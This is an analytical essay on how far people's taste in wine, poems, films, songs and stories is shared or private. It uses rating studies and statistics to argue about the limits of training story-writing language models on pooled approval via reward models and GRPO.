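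If Gallagher had tasted each wine twenty times, her average scores would have reflected her taste with most of the noise removed. Averaging the scores of twenty different judges also removes most of the noise, but it cancels out their individual preferences too. The result may be a poor guide for someone who shares Gallagher's taste, and adding more judges won't improve it.

Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the judges share. Bodington describes an experiment by Ashton in which judges rated New Jersey wines higher when told they were Californian, and Californian wines lower when told they were from New Jersey. Suppose a prestigious label adds 3 points to everyone's score, and each judge also errs at random by 4 points. With 100 judges, the random error in the average shrinks to 0.4 points, but the 3 points from the label remain. The judges may have enjoyed the wine more when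 they believed it was Californian, but a drinker who doesn't see the label won't get that extra enjoyment.

Price can influence ratings even when nobody reveals it. Bodington reports that, after a tasting, several judges said they had adjusted their ratings to fit what they assumed the wine cost. Others admitted scoring generously because medals are good for business. If most of a panel does this, the average score will reflect it.

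*An Analysis of Wine Critic Consensus* (Stuen, Miller and Stone, 2015) compared American wine publications' ratings of 853 wines and found moderately high agreement between most pairs of publications. A publication's agreement with the others did not appear to depend on whether its critics tasted blind. If reputation were the main source of agreement, publications whose critics could see the label should have agreed more. This is some evidence that the critics were responding to the wine, though labels could also bias critics in different directions and leave their overall agreement unchanged.

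Competitions can prevent some shared errors before they average the scores. Hiding the bottle removes the effect of the label, but not that of the wine's colour or the music in the room, both of which Bodington lists as possible influences. The effect of tasting order can't be removed in the same way, because every wine has to come somewhere in the series. If all the judges taste in the same order, the same wines benefit from their position with every judge. Giving each judge a different random order spreads that advantage across different wines, so averaging can reduce it like any other noise.

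## Agreement about poems, stories, films and songs written by people

The explanations offered for agreement about pictures lead to opposite predictions about writing. If people agree about photographs of beaches because beaches mean much the same to everyone, they should also agree about stories, since anyone who knows the language can follow what happens. But stories are artefacts, like paintings and buildings, and people may agree less about them because they judge them by what they have read and lived through. Starr adds that literature is a hard case for theories of beauty that begin with the senses, because much of its pleasure comes from character, plot and theme.

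### Haiku and sonnets

Belfi, Vessel and Starr (2017), in *Individual Ratings of Vividness Predict Aesthetic Appeal in Poetry*, asked people online to rate short poems. More than 400 took part, according to the Max Planck Society's *Pictures in your head*. Missouri S&T's *Research offers insight into poetry’s aesthetic appeal* lists the poems as 111 haiku by Japanese masters and the American novelist Richard Wright, and 16 sonnets from the sixteenth century to the present. After each poem, readers rated how vivid its imagery was, how positive or negative its emotion was, how emotionally arousing it was, and how much it appealed to them.

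Readers disagreed a great deal about which poems were appealing, but they generally agreed about whether a poem's emotion was positive or negative. People who rated abstract paintings likewise agreed on whether a work looked warm or happy, but not on whether they liked it.

Vividness of imagery was the best predictor of how much readers liked a poem, followed by the kind of emotion and its strength. This held across readers even though they preferred different poems, which is possible if the same poem is vivid to one reader and not to another. For example, Ruth grew up beside a pond and easily pictures the frog in a haiku, while Daniel pictures little. Both like poems that make them picture something, but they have different favourites. *Neural substrates of ambiguity and beauty in haiku poetry* cites several other studies in which vividness predicted how much people liked haiku, and others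 in which a reader's capacity for mental imagery mattered.

The link between vividness and liking may arise partly because readers who enjoy a poem rate its imagery more generously. The same person rated both straight after reading. Researchers could test this by rewriting a poem's images and checking whether readers' liking changed.

Older research seems to contradict the finding that readers disagree about poems. The critic I. A. Richards gave 13 poems to about 100 literature students, read their written impressions, and concluded that each student had reached a different verdict. But according to *On Elementary Affective Decisions*, a later researcher reanalysed Richards's data and ran two new studies with the same poems. Agreement was statistically significant on 37 of 40 scales, and it was very high on how much readers liked the poems.

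The choice of poems may explain much of this. Richards's poems were supposed to differ in quality, whereas editors and translators had already selected the haiku and sonnets. Also, with a hundred readers, even weak agreement will be statistically significant, so measuring how far tastes in writing overlap requires the correlation between two readers.

### What expert panels agree about

Psychologists who study creativity have collected many ratings of poems and stories using the *consensual assessment technique*, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. They ask people to make something, such as a collage or a poem, and have a panel of experts in that field rate how creative each result is. The experts work alone, without a rubric, and don't have to justify their ratings. They compare the works with one another, not with the best work in the field, so a high rating for a child's poem means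 only that the experts found it more creative than most of the other children's poems.

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, report that the reliability of such panels typically exceeds .70 and often reaches the .90s. These figures describe the panel's average, so they have the same weakness as the values of Cronbach's alpha for faces. Turning the formula for alpha round gives the agreement between two members of a panel of *k* experts:

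agreement = alpha / (*k* − (*k* − 1) × alpha)

Panels often have ten or more members. In a panel of ten, a reliability of .70 implies that two experts' ratings correlate at only .19, and a reliability of .90 implies .47. A correlation of .19 is about what was found between two students rating abstract paintings, and .47 is typical for ratings of faces. Both panels can be described with phrases such as "high inter-rater reliability".

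Earlier research used alpha to argue that the organisations which give annual film awards largely agree about the best films. Dekker and Popik (2013) disputed this after examining whether the organisations nominate and reward the same films in a given year.

Experts on these panels judge how creative a work is, which is different from how much they like it. In *Evaluating Poetry*, Chaudhuri (2024) treats a poem's creativity and its aesthetic appeal as separate judgments and predicts them with separate models. Expert panels therefore give only indirect evidence of how far readers' tastes agree.

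### Poets and students rating the same poems

Kaufman and colleagues wanted to know whether students could replace experts as judges, since experts are expensive and hard to assemble. They had 205 students each spend about ten minutes writing a haiku on a science fiction theme. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems' creativity from 1 to 6. The researchers left out four of the student raters, who had skipped too many poems.

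Alpha was .832 for the poets and .935 for the students, but the students' figure is higher because there were ten times as many of them. The formula gives an agreement of about .33 between two poets and .12 between two students. Kaufman and colleagues made a similar correction and estimated that ten students would have an alpha of .575. They also give a "corrected" alpha of .804 for ten poets, but don't explain why the figure needed correcting when the panel already had ten members. If .804 is right, the agreement between two poets was about .29.

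The table compares these panels with one of Amabile's, which Kaufman and colleagues also describe. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Panel | Works | Raters | Reliability of the average | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published poets | Students' haiku | 10 | .83 | .33 |
| Students | Students' haiku | 102 | .94 | .12 |
| Students with no art training | Students' collages | 14 | .93 | .49 |

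The low agreement among students could come from private standards or from noise. Nobody rated the poems again on another day, so the data can't separate the two. Raters were told to read all the poems twice, and students doing this for course credit may not have given every haiku their full attention. The poets may have agreed for a reason other than expertise. All ten had answered a notice on a website for former members of a poetry workshop, and they might have picked up similar standards at the workshop.

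The poets' and students' average ratings correlated at .216. If the two groups had shared one standard and differed only in how noisily they applied it, averages this reliable should have correlated at about .88. The students did share a standard with one another, but it was mostly different from the poets'. Even with an unlimited number of students, the correlation would have risen only to about .22. The ratings of a single poet and a single student correlated at only about .05.

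Kaufman and colleagues compare the student judges to voters in popular film awards, whose choices differ from those of the Academy Awards but may be a better guide to what will sell. They don't conclude that the student judges were wrong, and they doubt that prize-winning poets are the ideal judges of haiku that students wrote in ten minutes. Writing teachers, who read a lot of beginners' work, might be better.

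The researchers' explanation of the difference in average ratings, 3.09 from the poets and 4.47 from the students, is less convincing. They attribute it to the poets' higher standards, but raters were instructed to spread the poems roughly evenly over the six levels, which should give an average near 3.5 however high a rater's standards are. The paper also lists a highest average rating of 6.88 from the students, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 6. If the students used a longer scale, the correlations could still be sound, but the comparison of averages would be meaningless.

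Untrained people sometimes agree too. In Amabile's study, two untrained students agreed about collages at .49, more than the poets did about haiku, though the students rated only 20 collages. In an earlier study, gifted high school students who were keen on writing agreed well with one another, and their ratings correlated significantly with those of experts. Kaufman and Baer (2012) suggest in *Beyond New and Appropriate* that such "quasi-experts" may be a reasonable compromise. Practice in the field might matter more than professional standing, which would fit Hume's description of a true judge.

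### Films

Most adults have seen hundreds of films, so ordinary viewers have more practice judging films than ordinary students have judging haiku. Pascal Wallisch and Jake Whritner studied how far viewers agree in 2017. Inverse reports that they surveyed 3,204 people about 209 films released between 1985 and 2004. People rated the films they had seen from 0 to 4 stars. The researchers also collected ratings from 42 critics and rating sites, according to *Our taste in movies is highly idiosyncratic* (2017), a New York University press release.

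In The Creativity Post's *Predicting Movie Taste*, Wallisch reports that two viewers' ratings of the films both had seen correlated at .26 on average, and two critics' at .39. Two viewers' ratings typically differed by about 1.25 stars. By a rough calculation, the difference would have been about 1.45 stars if their tastes were unrelated and their ratings just as spread out, so knowing one viewer's opinion helps only a little in guessing another's.

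A randomly chosen critic predicted a viewer's ratings no better than another viewer did. The average rating on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where members of the public vote, did much better, correlating with a single viewer's ratings at .49. With an agreement of .26 between viewers, the maximum for an average of any number of votes is .51, the square root of .26.

The press release mentions "superpredictors", individual viewers who predicted other people's ratings as well as the best public averages did. Someone whose own taste happened to match the average would predict just as well by reporting what she liked, so superpredictors need not have any special insight into other people.

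Rotten Tomatoes scores, which combine critics' reviews, correlated at only .33 with a viewer's ratings, but at .55 with a critic's. Washington Square News, New York University's student newspaper, overstated the result when it took the study to show that critics' ratings have no bearing on how much an individual likes a film (*Don’t Judge a Film by its Rating*, 2017). If a viewer's ratings correlate at .51 with the general audience's average and at .33 with the critics' average, the two averages must correlate at roughly .65. *Are film critics losing sync with audiences?* (Follows) also finds a strong correlation between critics' and audiences' average scores.

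Critics and audiences were much closer about films than poets and students were about haiku. One reason may be that viewers have had more practice. Another is that people who rate a famous film already know its reputation, whereas the students had never seen the haiku before. Knowing the reputation would make viewers seem to agree more than they would if they had heard nothing about the films beforehand.

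Other features of the survey could have raised or lowered the figure. People were rating films from memory and might have seen them years before, which adds noise and lowers agreement. They had also chosen what to watch. Daniel finds horror silly and avoids it, so the data would contain few of the low ratings he would give horror films and would understate his disagreement with Ruth. Pairs of people who had seen more of the same films tended to agree more, at least up to about 100 films, perhaps because people with similar tastes choose similar films.

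Age and gender explained little of the disagreement. Men agreed with one another slightly more than women did, but agreement was low in both groups. The sample was mostly young, so it provides little evidence about differences between generations. A studio that makes a film for "young women" is making it for people whose tastes differ widely.

### Songs and the effect of visible votes

A film's reputation is hard to separate from people's ratings of it because each film has only one history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, solved this by creating several "worlds" in which the same songs could gain separate reputations. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults, to a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to any song, rate it from one to five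 stars, and then download it.

The researchers randomly assigned visitors to groups. About a fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were split among eight separate "worlds" and could also see how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads. If success depended only on the songs' general appeal, the same songs should have been the most downloaded in every world.

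In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who chose independently. The most popular songs also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Songs that did best in the independent group rarely failed, and those that did worst rarely became hits, but almost any other result was possible.

Visible download counts changed which songs people downloaded, but had little effect on how often they downloaded a song they played. In the first experiment, people downloaded about 30 per cent of the songs they played when they could see the counts and 29 per cent when they couldn't. The counts could have changed people's choices without changing their opinion of any song, because the median visitor played only one. A song with few downloads may have failed because hardly anybody heard it.

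A second experiment listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over the page. The songs' success became more unequal and less predictable. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to stronger social influence, but people may play songs at the top of a list more often regardless of what they think the order means. The participants also differed, with 36 per cent female in the first experiment and 74 per cent in the second. Comparing the two experiments therefore gives weaker evidence than comparing groups within each one, where participants were randomly assigned to see the download counts or not.

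Visible votes can produce a favourite even when readers like two stories equally well. If 1,000 readers vote without seeing earlier votes, each story will usually get between 47 and 53 per cent. Now suppose that each story starts with one vote and each new reader follows the crowd, so that a story with 70 per cent of the votes so far has a 70 per cent chance of getting the next one. In this model, known as Pólya's urn, every final split is equally likely, so half the time one story ends with more than three quarters of the votes.

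Real readers follow the crowd less closely, but any tendency to do so makes taste look more shared than it is. The readers in the model have no common preference and seem to agree because they all saw the same early votes. Someone who looked only at the final count would see a clear favourite, and could probably find qualities in the winning story to explain it. Salganik and colleagues make the same point about hits, whose success seems predictable afterwards. They conjecture that experts fail to predict hits because people's existing preferences don't settle the outcome, not because the experts are incompetent.

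More votes do not correct for the influence of early votes, just as more judges do not correct for a prestigious wine label. But a label favours the same wine at every tasting, while early votes may favour a different story each time, so the error can be seen only by comparing separate groups of readers. Developers avoid this problem when they ask people to compare two stories in private. A reward model trained on upvotes or star ratings from public websites will learn some of the accidents of early voting as if they were taste.

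### How private taste in fiction might be

None of the studies of poems, films and songs described above had people rate the same works on two occasions, so they can't separate private taste from noise. A study that does this for fiction may exist, but the estimate here of the beholder index for stories has to rely on indirect evidence.

In *Differences in Gender and Ethnicity as Measured by Ratings of Three Writing Tasks* (Kaufman, Baer and Gentile, 2004), 13 experts rated 104 stories by eighth-grade pupils and similar numbers of poems and personal narratives. For a panel of that size, the usual reliabilities of .70 to .90 would imply an agreement between two experts of .15 to .41. The figures measured directly for poems and films cover much the same range, at .12 for students, .26 for film viewers and .33 for poets.

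Suppose readers are about as consistent with themselves as people who rate pictures, whose self-consistency is mostly between .57 and .74. If two readers agree about stories as much as two viewers agree about films, dividing agreement by self-consistency leaves a beholder index between .54 and .65. The index would be between .42 and .55 if readers agreed as much as the poets did, and about .8 if they agreed as much as the students did. The film figure seems the best guide for ordinary readers, because it concerns liking and most films tell a story. By that figure, somewhat more than half of stable taste in fiction would be private, more than for faces and less than for abstract paintings.

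This estimate is rough because it depends on how consistent readers are assumed to be with themselves. If their ratings of stories correlated at only .40 with their earlier ratings, an agreement of .26 would mean that just 35 per cent of stable taste was private. Like any beholder index, the estimate also depends on how much the items vary.

Asking readers to rate a story twice is also harder than asking them to rate a face twice, because someone who knows the ending reads the story differently the second time. In *Affinity for Poetry and Aesthetic Appreciation of Joyful and Sad Poems*, 128 people read every poem twice before rating it, because earlier research suggested that rereading deepens appreciation. If Ruth likes a ghost story less once she knows who the ghost is, and Daniel likes it more because he notices how well the author prepared the ending, the usual calculation would count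 both changes as noise.

Researchers could get round this by having each person read several new stories by each of a number of authors over some weeks. If Ruth kept rating one author's stories higher than other readers did, that would be private taste, measured without her having to read any story twice. The method would miss preferences about a single story, so it would give a minimum for private taste.

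## What an average of approvals measures when taste is partly private

### The square-root ceiling

If an unlimited number of readers rated the same stories, noise and private taste would both cancel out of the average, leaving only shared taste.

Ruth's stable taste consists of shared taste plus her private taste. To find out how well the average matches it, we divide what the two have in common, which is the variance of shared taste, by the product of their standard deviations:

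correlation = shared / (√shared × √(shared + private)) = √(1 − beholder index)

Adding raters can raise the correlation between their average and a typical person's stable taste only up to a limit. If half of stable taste is private, that limit is .71. It is lower for someone whose private tastes are stronger than most people's.

The beholder indices that Leder and colleagues found for their Viennese raters give a ceiling of .80 for men's faces and .51 for abstract paintings. It is easier to see what these correlations mean by turning them into choices. If appeal follows a bell curve, the average and a single person prefer the same one of two random items with probability

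1/2 + arcsin(correlation) / π

where the arcsine is in radians. This gives 79 per cent for faces and 67 per cent for paintings, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A gallery that chose between two abstract paintings by asking everyone in the world would still pick the wrong one for a given viewer a third of the time.

That viewer's own earlier ratings would be a better guide. For the paintings, a single rating correlates at .84 with the rater's stable taste, which is the square root of her self-consistency. Her ratings from last week would identify the painting she really prefers in about 82 per cent of pairs. Even for faces, where people share much more of their taste, her own ratings would do slightly better than the average of everyone else's. But they exist only for things she has already seen, so a gallery can't use them to predict how she will react to a new painting.

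### What more raters can improve

Turning the formula for alpha round gives the number of raters needed for an average of a given reliability:

number of raters = reliability × (1 − agreement) / (agreement × (1 − reliability))

An average rating reaches a reliability of .90 with 9 raters if their agreement is .5, as it was for faces, and with 39 raters if it is .19, as it was for paintings. The table also includes the earlier rough estimate for stories, which is based on agreement about films.

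| | Beholder index | Ceiling | Pairs where the average of everyone matches one person's preference | Pairs where her own earlier ratings match it | Raters needed for a reliability of .90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's faces | .36 | .80 | 79% | 85% | 9 |
| Abstract paintings | .74 | .51 | 67% | 82% | 39 |
| Stories (rough estimate) | .54–.65 | .59–.68 | 70–74% | – | 26 |

Averaging more people's ratings reduces noise but does not recover a viewer's private taste. One stranger's ratings of two abstract paintings would correctly predict which one a viewer prefers about 57 per cent of the time. The average of 39 strangers' ratings would do so 66 per cent of the time, and averaging everyone's ratings would raise that only to 67 per cent.

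Developers often have far fewer ratings per item than this. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives three annotators per item as an example of what existing datasets contain. With an agreement of .19, the average of three people's ratings has a reliability of only .41. That matters less for a reward model than for a gallery, because the reward model doesn't have to score each story from that story's own ratings. It can learn that readers like vivid openings from thousands of stories that each have a vivid opening and only one rating. But learning this way still averages across people, so the ceiling still applies.

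### Three stories and two kinds of reader

Suppose half of all readers share Ruth's taste and the other half share Daniel's. X is a ghost story, Y is about a divorce, and Z is a pleasant story about a dog.

| Story | Readers like Ruth | Readers like Daniel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Y | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A publisher who goes by average ratings will choose Z. Everyone then gets a story they rate 6, although each person would rate another story 9. The averages don't show this. About 99 per cent of the stable variation in the ratings is private, and the publisher has chosen on the basis of the other 1 per cent.

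Pairwise votes give a different result: all three stories tie. Readers like Ruth prefer X to Z and Z to Y, while readers like Daniel have the opposite order, so every pair splits the vote evenly. The votes don't show that half the readers can hardly stand X, or that nobody minds Z.

Real readers sometimes waver between two works, and how often they do can reveal how strong their preference is. Suppose each reader follows Bradley and Terry's rule, in which the difference in points sets the odds. A reader like Ruth, for whom X is 3 points better than Z, chooses X about 95 per cent of the time. A reader like Daniel, for whom Z is 4 points better than X, chooses Z about 98 per cent of the time. Z would then win 51.5 per cent of its comparisons with X, and the same share with Y. Votes can therefore contain some information about the strength of preferences, but only because people are inconsistent,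 and in this example it moves the result just 1.5 percentage points from an even split.

A slight imbalance among the readers can outweigh it. If 51 per cent were like Ruth and nobody wavered, X would win 51 per cent of its comparisons with each of the other stories and would come first in a vote. Its average rating would be only 5.6, below Z's 6, because 49 per cent of readers would rate it 2.

### How a reward model combines divided votes

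A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each story one score, so it has to turn the votes of both groups into a single ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out which ranking it produces. The paper calls anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's data "hidden context", including who was choosing, their mood and the criteria they had in mind. Both private taste and noise therefore count as hidden context.

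They proved that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks items by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An item's Borda count is the average probability that people choose it over another item. In the example with equal groups, X, Y and Z all have a Borda count of one half, so the reward model gives them the same score and cannot show that each reader has a clear favourite.

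Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that the Borda count and average ratings put items in the same order if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every item, as long as that distribution isn't too unusual. The square-root ceiling depends on roughly the same assumption, so where that assumption holds, the ceiling applies to reward models as well as to averages of ratings.

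It is unlikely to hold for stories, because some divide readers more than others do. Suppose everyone rates a typical story 5. Everyone rates a safe story 7, while half of readers rate a divisive one 10 and half rate it 4, so both average 7. The safe story beats a typical story in every comparison, but the divisive one wins only half of the time, so the reward model gives the safe story a much higher score despite their equal averages. Among poor stories, the effect reverses. If both averaged 4, the safe story would never beat a typical one, while a divisive story that half of readers rated 7 and half rated 1 would win half of the time. Training pushes a language model towards the stories with the highest scores, so the first case should matter more. A reward model trained on votes would then favour safe stories even more than average ratings do.

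Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Leaving it out makes the answers slightly better for most people and much worse for those who need the money. Mentioning the grant has a higher average benefit than leaving it out but a lower Borda count, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

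More votes would not solve this problem in general. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the order of average ratings from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, because different sets of preferences can produce identical votes. A model trained to predict people's numerical ratings by minimising squared error recovers the averages. That would fix the grant example but not the example of the three stories, where Z has the highest average rating.

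Their results also imply that raters can have a reason to vote dishonestly, as voters sometimes do under the Borda count. A reader who wants more ghost stories might vote against a good historical novel because it is a close rival to them. Paid annotators probably have little interest in doing this, but it could be a problem when a system learns from its own users' votes.

### Merit, shared weaknesses and small differences

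The ceiling limits how well pooled approval can match one person's taste, but it doesn't determine whether the shared part of taste is worth rewarding. Readers may agree because a story is good or because they share a weakness for length, polish or familiar plots. Both raise a pooled score in the same way, and averaging over more readers removes neither, just as averaging over more tasters doesn't remove the effect of a prestigious wine label.

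When many ratings are averaged, even a slight weakness that readers share can outweigh much stronger private tastes. Suppose private taste typically moves a reader's rating up or down by 2 points, and a neat closing sentence adds 0.2 points for everybody. In the average of 10,000 readers, private tastes mostly cancel out, leaving an effect of about 0.02 points, while the closing sentence still adds the full 0.2.

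*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looks for this kind of effect in the data used to train reward models. It cites earlier findings that people's preferences correlate with response length, and concludes that standard RLHF can magnify such quirks in the data. But a longer answer may also contain more of what the reader needs. To separate surface features from useful content, the researchers change one surface feature of a response at a time and compare the reward model's preferences with people's.

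Readers who rarely agree on which story is better can still share a preference about style. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of machine-written stories. They hardly agreed on which story in a pair was better, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .070. (Unlike Cronbach's alpha, this measures agreement between raters, not the reliability of their average, and 0 is the level expected by chance.) Yet a story's share of the votes had a correlation of −.59 with the length of its sentences, so the students tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences. This could be good taste, and sentence length may also go along with something else they liked. A reward model trained on their votes could still learn to reward short sentences, because the votes would contain little else for it to learn.

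The training method can make small differences count for more. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, a language model writes several responses to one request and the reward model scores them. The standard version then rescales each score:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

The language model becomes more likely to produce responses with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative one. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) illustrates the problem by comparing three responses that score 0, .5 and 1 with three that score .45, .5 and .55. After rescaling, both groups have advantages of about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so a gap of .05 has the same effect on training as a gap of .5.

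The same thing would happen to the three stories. With 51 per cent of readers like Ruth, a Bradley-Terry model would give X, Z and Y scores of about .03, 0 and −.03. With 90 per cent like Ruth, the scores would be about 1.6, 0 and −1.6. Rescaling makes the two sets of scores identical, so a 51 per cent majority has as much influence on each training step as a 90 per cent majority.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this effect in image generation. Reward models often gave nearly the same score to similar images made for one request, and rescaling turned the tiny gaps into large advantages. The scores kept rising during training while the images got worse, becoming oversaturated with one reward model and unnaturally dark with another. The cause may be faults in the reward models rather than weaknesses the human raters shared, but rescaling would amplify either.

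Their solution compares every pair of images in a group and uses each image's share of wins as its score. They report that this reduced the problem and produced better images. It works when one image really is better and the difference is merely hard to score. It seems less suitable for private taste, because each comparison counts as a full win or loss. If the comparison model had learned that 51 per cent of people prefer X to Z, X would still get the full win.

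*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* instead subtracts the group's average from each reward and multiplies the result by a fixed number, which keeps small gaps small. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour, and with this method the penalty can outweigh a trivial gain. But as Wang and colleagues point out about a similar remedy, shrinking the advantages only weakens the training signal and doesn't change its direction.

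### Whether one model's stories are too similar

GRPO compares one model's responses to the same request. If those responses are nearly equal in general appeal, readers' choices between them should depend more on private taste than their choices between published stories do. This is an inference from studies of faces and pictures. To test it, people would have to judge many stories that one model wrote for the same request, with repeated judgments or some other way to separate private taste from noise. No such study seems to exist.

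The inference may also be wrong. When Hönekopp selected faces of middling appeal, private taste stayed as strong as before, because those faces still differed in many other ways. Ten stories about a lighthouse keeper by one model might differ less in every way, which would weaken the effect of private taste too.

The table illustrates each possibility, starting from invented figures that roughly match how much viewers agree about films. In both narrower sets, the standard deviation of the stories' general appeal is half as large, so the variance due to shared taste falls from 4 to 1.

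| | Shared | Private | Noise | Agreement | Self-consistency | Beholder index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied stories | 4 | 6 | 5 | .27 | .67 | .60 |
| Equally appealing but otherwise varied | 1 | 6 | 5 | .08 | .58 | .86 |
| Alike in every way | 1 | 1.5 | 5 | .13 | .33 | .60 |

Readers would agree little in both narrower sets. Among equally appealing stories, most of the disagreement would reflect private taste, which pooling votes would lose. If the stories were alike in every way, most of it would be noise, and readers would hardly care which story they got. Only self-consistency, or how often readers repeat their own judgments when asked again, clearly separates the two cases.

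Researchers disagree about how alike language models' responses are. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. On a measure of similarity in meaning, a model's answers to one request averaged above .8 in 79 per cent of cases, while randomly paired answers scored between .1 and .2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will be similar. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above .8 even when the two answers expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original study passed .8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. But nobody had measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be, so it is hard to say how unusual the models are.

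Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models often repeat an idea. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. But similarity in meaning is only indirect evidence about appeal. Two poems that compare time to a river may differ greatly in quality, and a ghost story and a story about a divorce may be equally popular.

Ratings are more direct evidence. Jiang and colleagues took 50 requests with 15 answers each and collected 25 ratings of every answer, along with 25 votes on each of 500 pairs. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and the answers' average ratings were often close, as one would expect if item range were narrow. The reward models did worse on answers of similar average quality, giving clearly different scores to answers that people liked equally on average.

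*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) examines three annotators' ratings of emojis that language models had chosen to go with sentences. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.7 per cent of the total variation in ratings, while differences in the annotators' generosity accounted for 22.1 per cent. Leaving out a single annotator could change which model came first, and one model's place ranged from first to last. The task is small, and the study compares different models rather than one model's repeated answers, but it shows that very little of the variation in ratings can come from the difference a developer wants to measure.

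The study of psychological depth, which comes closer to fiction, attributes the students' low agreement to small differences in quality between stories by the newest models. It notes that an older set of stories, with larger differences, had produced averages with a moderate reliability of .60. That figure isn't directly comparable with the .070, which describes individual raters rather than an average. By the formula for alpha, the average of seven students who agreed at .070 would have a reliability of about .35. Agreement about the newer stories still looks lower, but by much less than the published figures suggest. The older study also used ratings instead of choices.

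Annotators can agree much more about machine-written stories when the stories are likely to differ more in quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that pairs of annotators chose the same story in 76.8 to 84.8 per cent of comparisons between a newly trained model and the small model it started from. Such percentages depend on how often one side wins. Two annotators who each chose the trained model's story 80 per cent of the time would match in 68 per cent of comparisons by chance alone. The reported figures are higher, and the paper describes the agreement as moderate.

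*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) suggests why agreement might fall as models improve. Raters of AI-generated designs agreed about flaws that anyone could check, such as illegible text. Once a design was competent, their rankings depended more on personal taste. If the same holds for fiction, pooled approval would be most useful early in training, when it can remove faults that nearly every reader dislikes.

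Agreement depends on more than the range of items, because different groups of readers can agree to different degrees about the same texts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with Master of Fine Arts (MFA) training and 516 other college-educated readers compared passages written by people and by AI. Agreement on writing quality, measured by kappa, was .41 among the MFA readers and .08 among the others.

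A narrow set of responses can also hide private taste, because people can choose only from what they are offered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 language models' answers with the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries. People differed widely in whether they preferred answers that reflected secular or traditional values, but the models rarely gave traditional answers, so a set of four responses usually contained none. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers with diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent. The study concerns values rather than taste in fiction, but a developer would learn just as little about how many readers want a ghost story from votes on four stories about kindly lighthouse keepers.

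### The argument against pooled approval

These results suggest an argument against training a language model to write stories on pooled approval:

1. The purpose of the training is to give each reader a story that he or she will like.
2. Much of readers' stable taste in stories is private.
3. A pooled score contains only shared taste, however many people contribute to it.
4. Training pushes the model towards the stories with the highest scores, even when the differences are small or come from a shared weakness.
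5. Some other reward would give readers stories that they like more.

Therefore, pooled approval is a poor reward for writing stories.

The argument fails where its first premise is false. A broadcaster with one evening slot has to show everyone the same drama, and a city has to choose one design for a bridge. If the aim is for people to like the result as much as possible on average, the option with the highest average rating is the right choice, even if it is nobody's favourite. A magazine that could print only one of the three stories would do best to print the dog story. This supports average ratings but not votes, which would put the ghost story first if 51 per cent of readers were like Ruth. The raters also have to resemble the audience. Students' opinions of haiku, for example, would have been a poor guide to what the poets liked.

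A language model can write a different story for each reader, so it doesn't have to compromise. But without information about a reader, its best single guess is still the story with the highest average rating. The fifth premise is therefore crucial, because pooled approval is a poor reward only in comparison with something better, which would have to use information about the reader or offer a choice. If the model offered both the ghost story and the divorce story, every reader could have a story they would rate 9. Users also reveal some of their taste in their requests. Ruth, for example, can ask for a ghost story, though this is less useful to her if Daniel is one of the people whose votes decide what a good ghost story is.

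Another reply is that shared taste is useful even when it is the smaller part of taste. Suppose a gallery picks the most popular of ten abstract paintings. Using Leder and colleagues' figures and assuming a bell curve, a viewer would rate that painting about 1.0 point higher, on average, than a typical one, and her own favourite about 2.1 points higher. The popular choice gives her about half of the possible benefit without the gallery knowing anything about her, and about 82 per cent of viewers would like it better than a typical painting. That is a good result when three quarters of stable taste in abstract paintings is private.

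Even with a ceiling of .51, the popular choice can benefit a viewer considerably if the paintings differ in general appeal, but the benefit shrinks as their appeal becomes more similar. If general appeal varied half as much across the ten paintings, the popular choice would gain the viewer only about 0.5 points.

The fourth premise is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on how developers train the model. They can avoid amplifying small differences, stop training early, or test whether a rising score comes from length or polish. A shared weakness for length or polish is a fault in what people approve of, and it would be a problem even if nobody had private taste.

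The second premise is the least certain. Low agreement about stories might come mostly from noise, in which case pooling is the right remedy. If readers agreed about stories as much as viewers agree about films, but their self-consistency were only .40, the ceiling would be about .81, close to the ceiling for faces.

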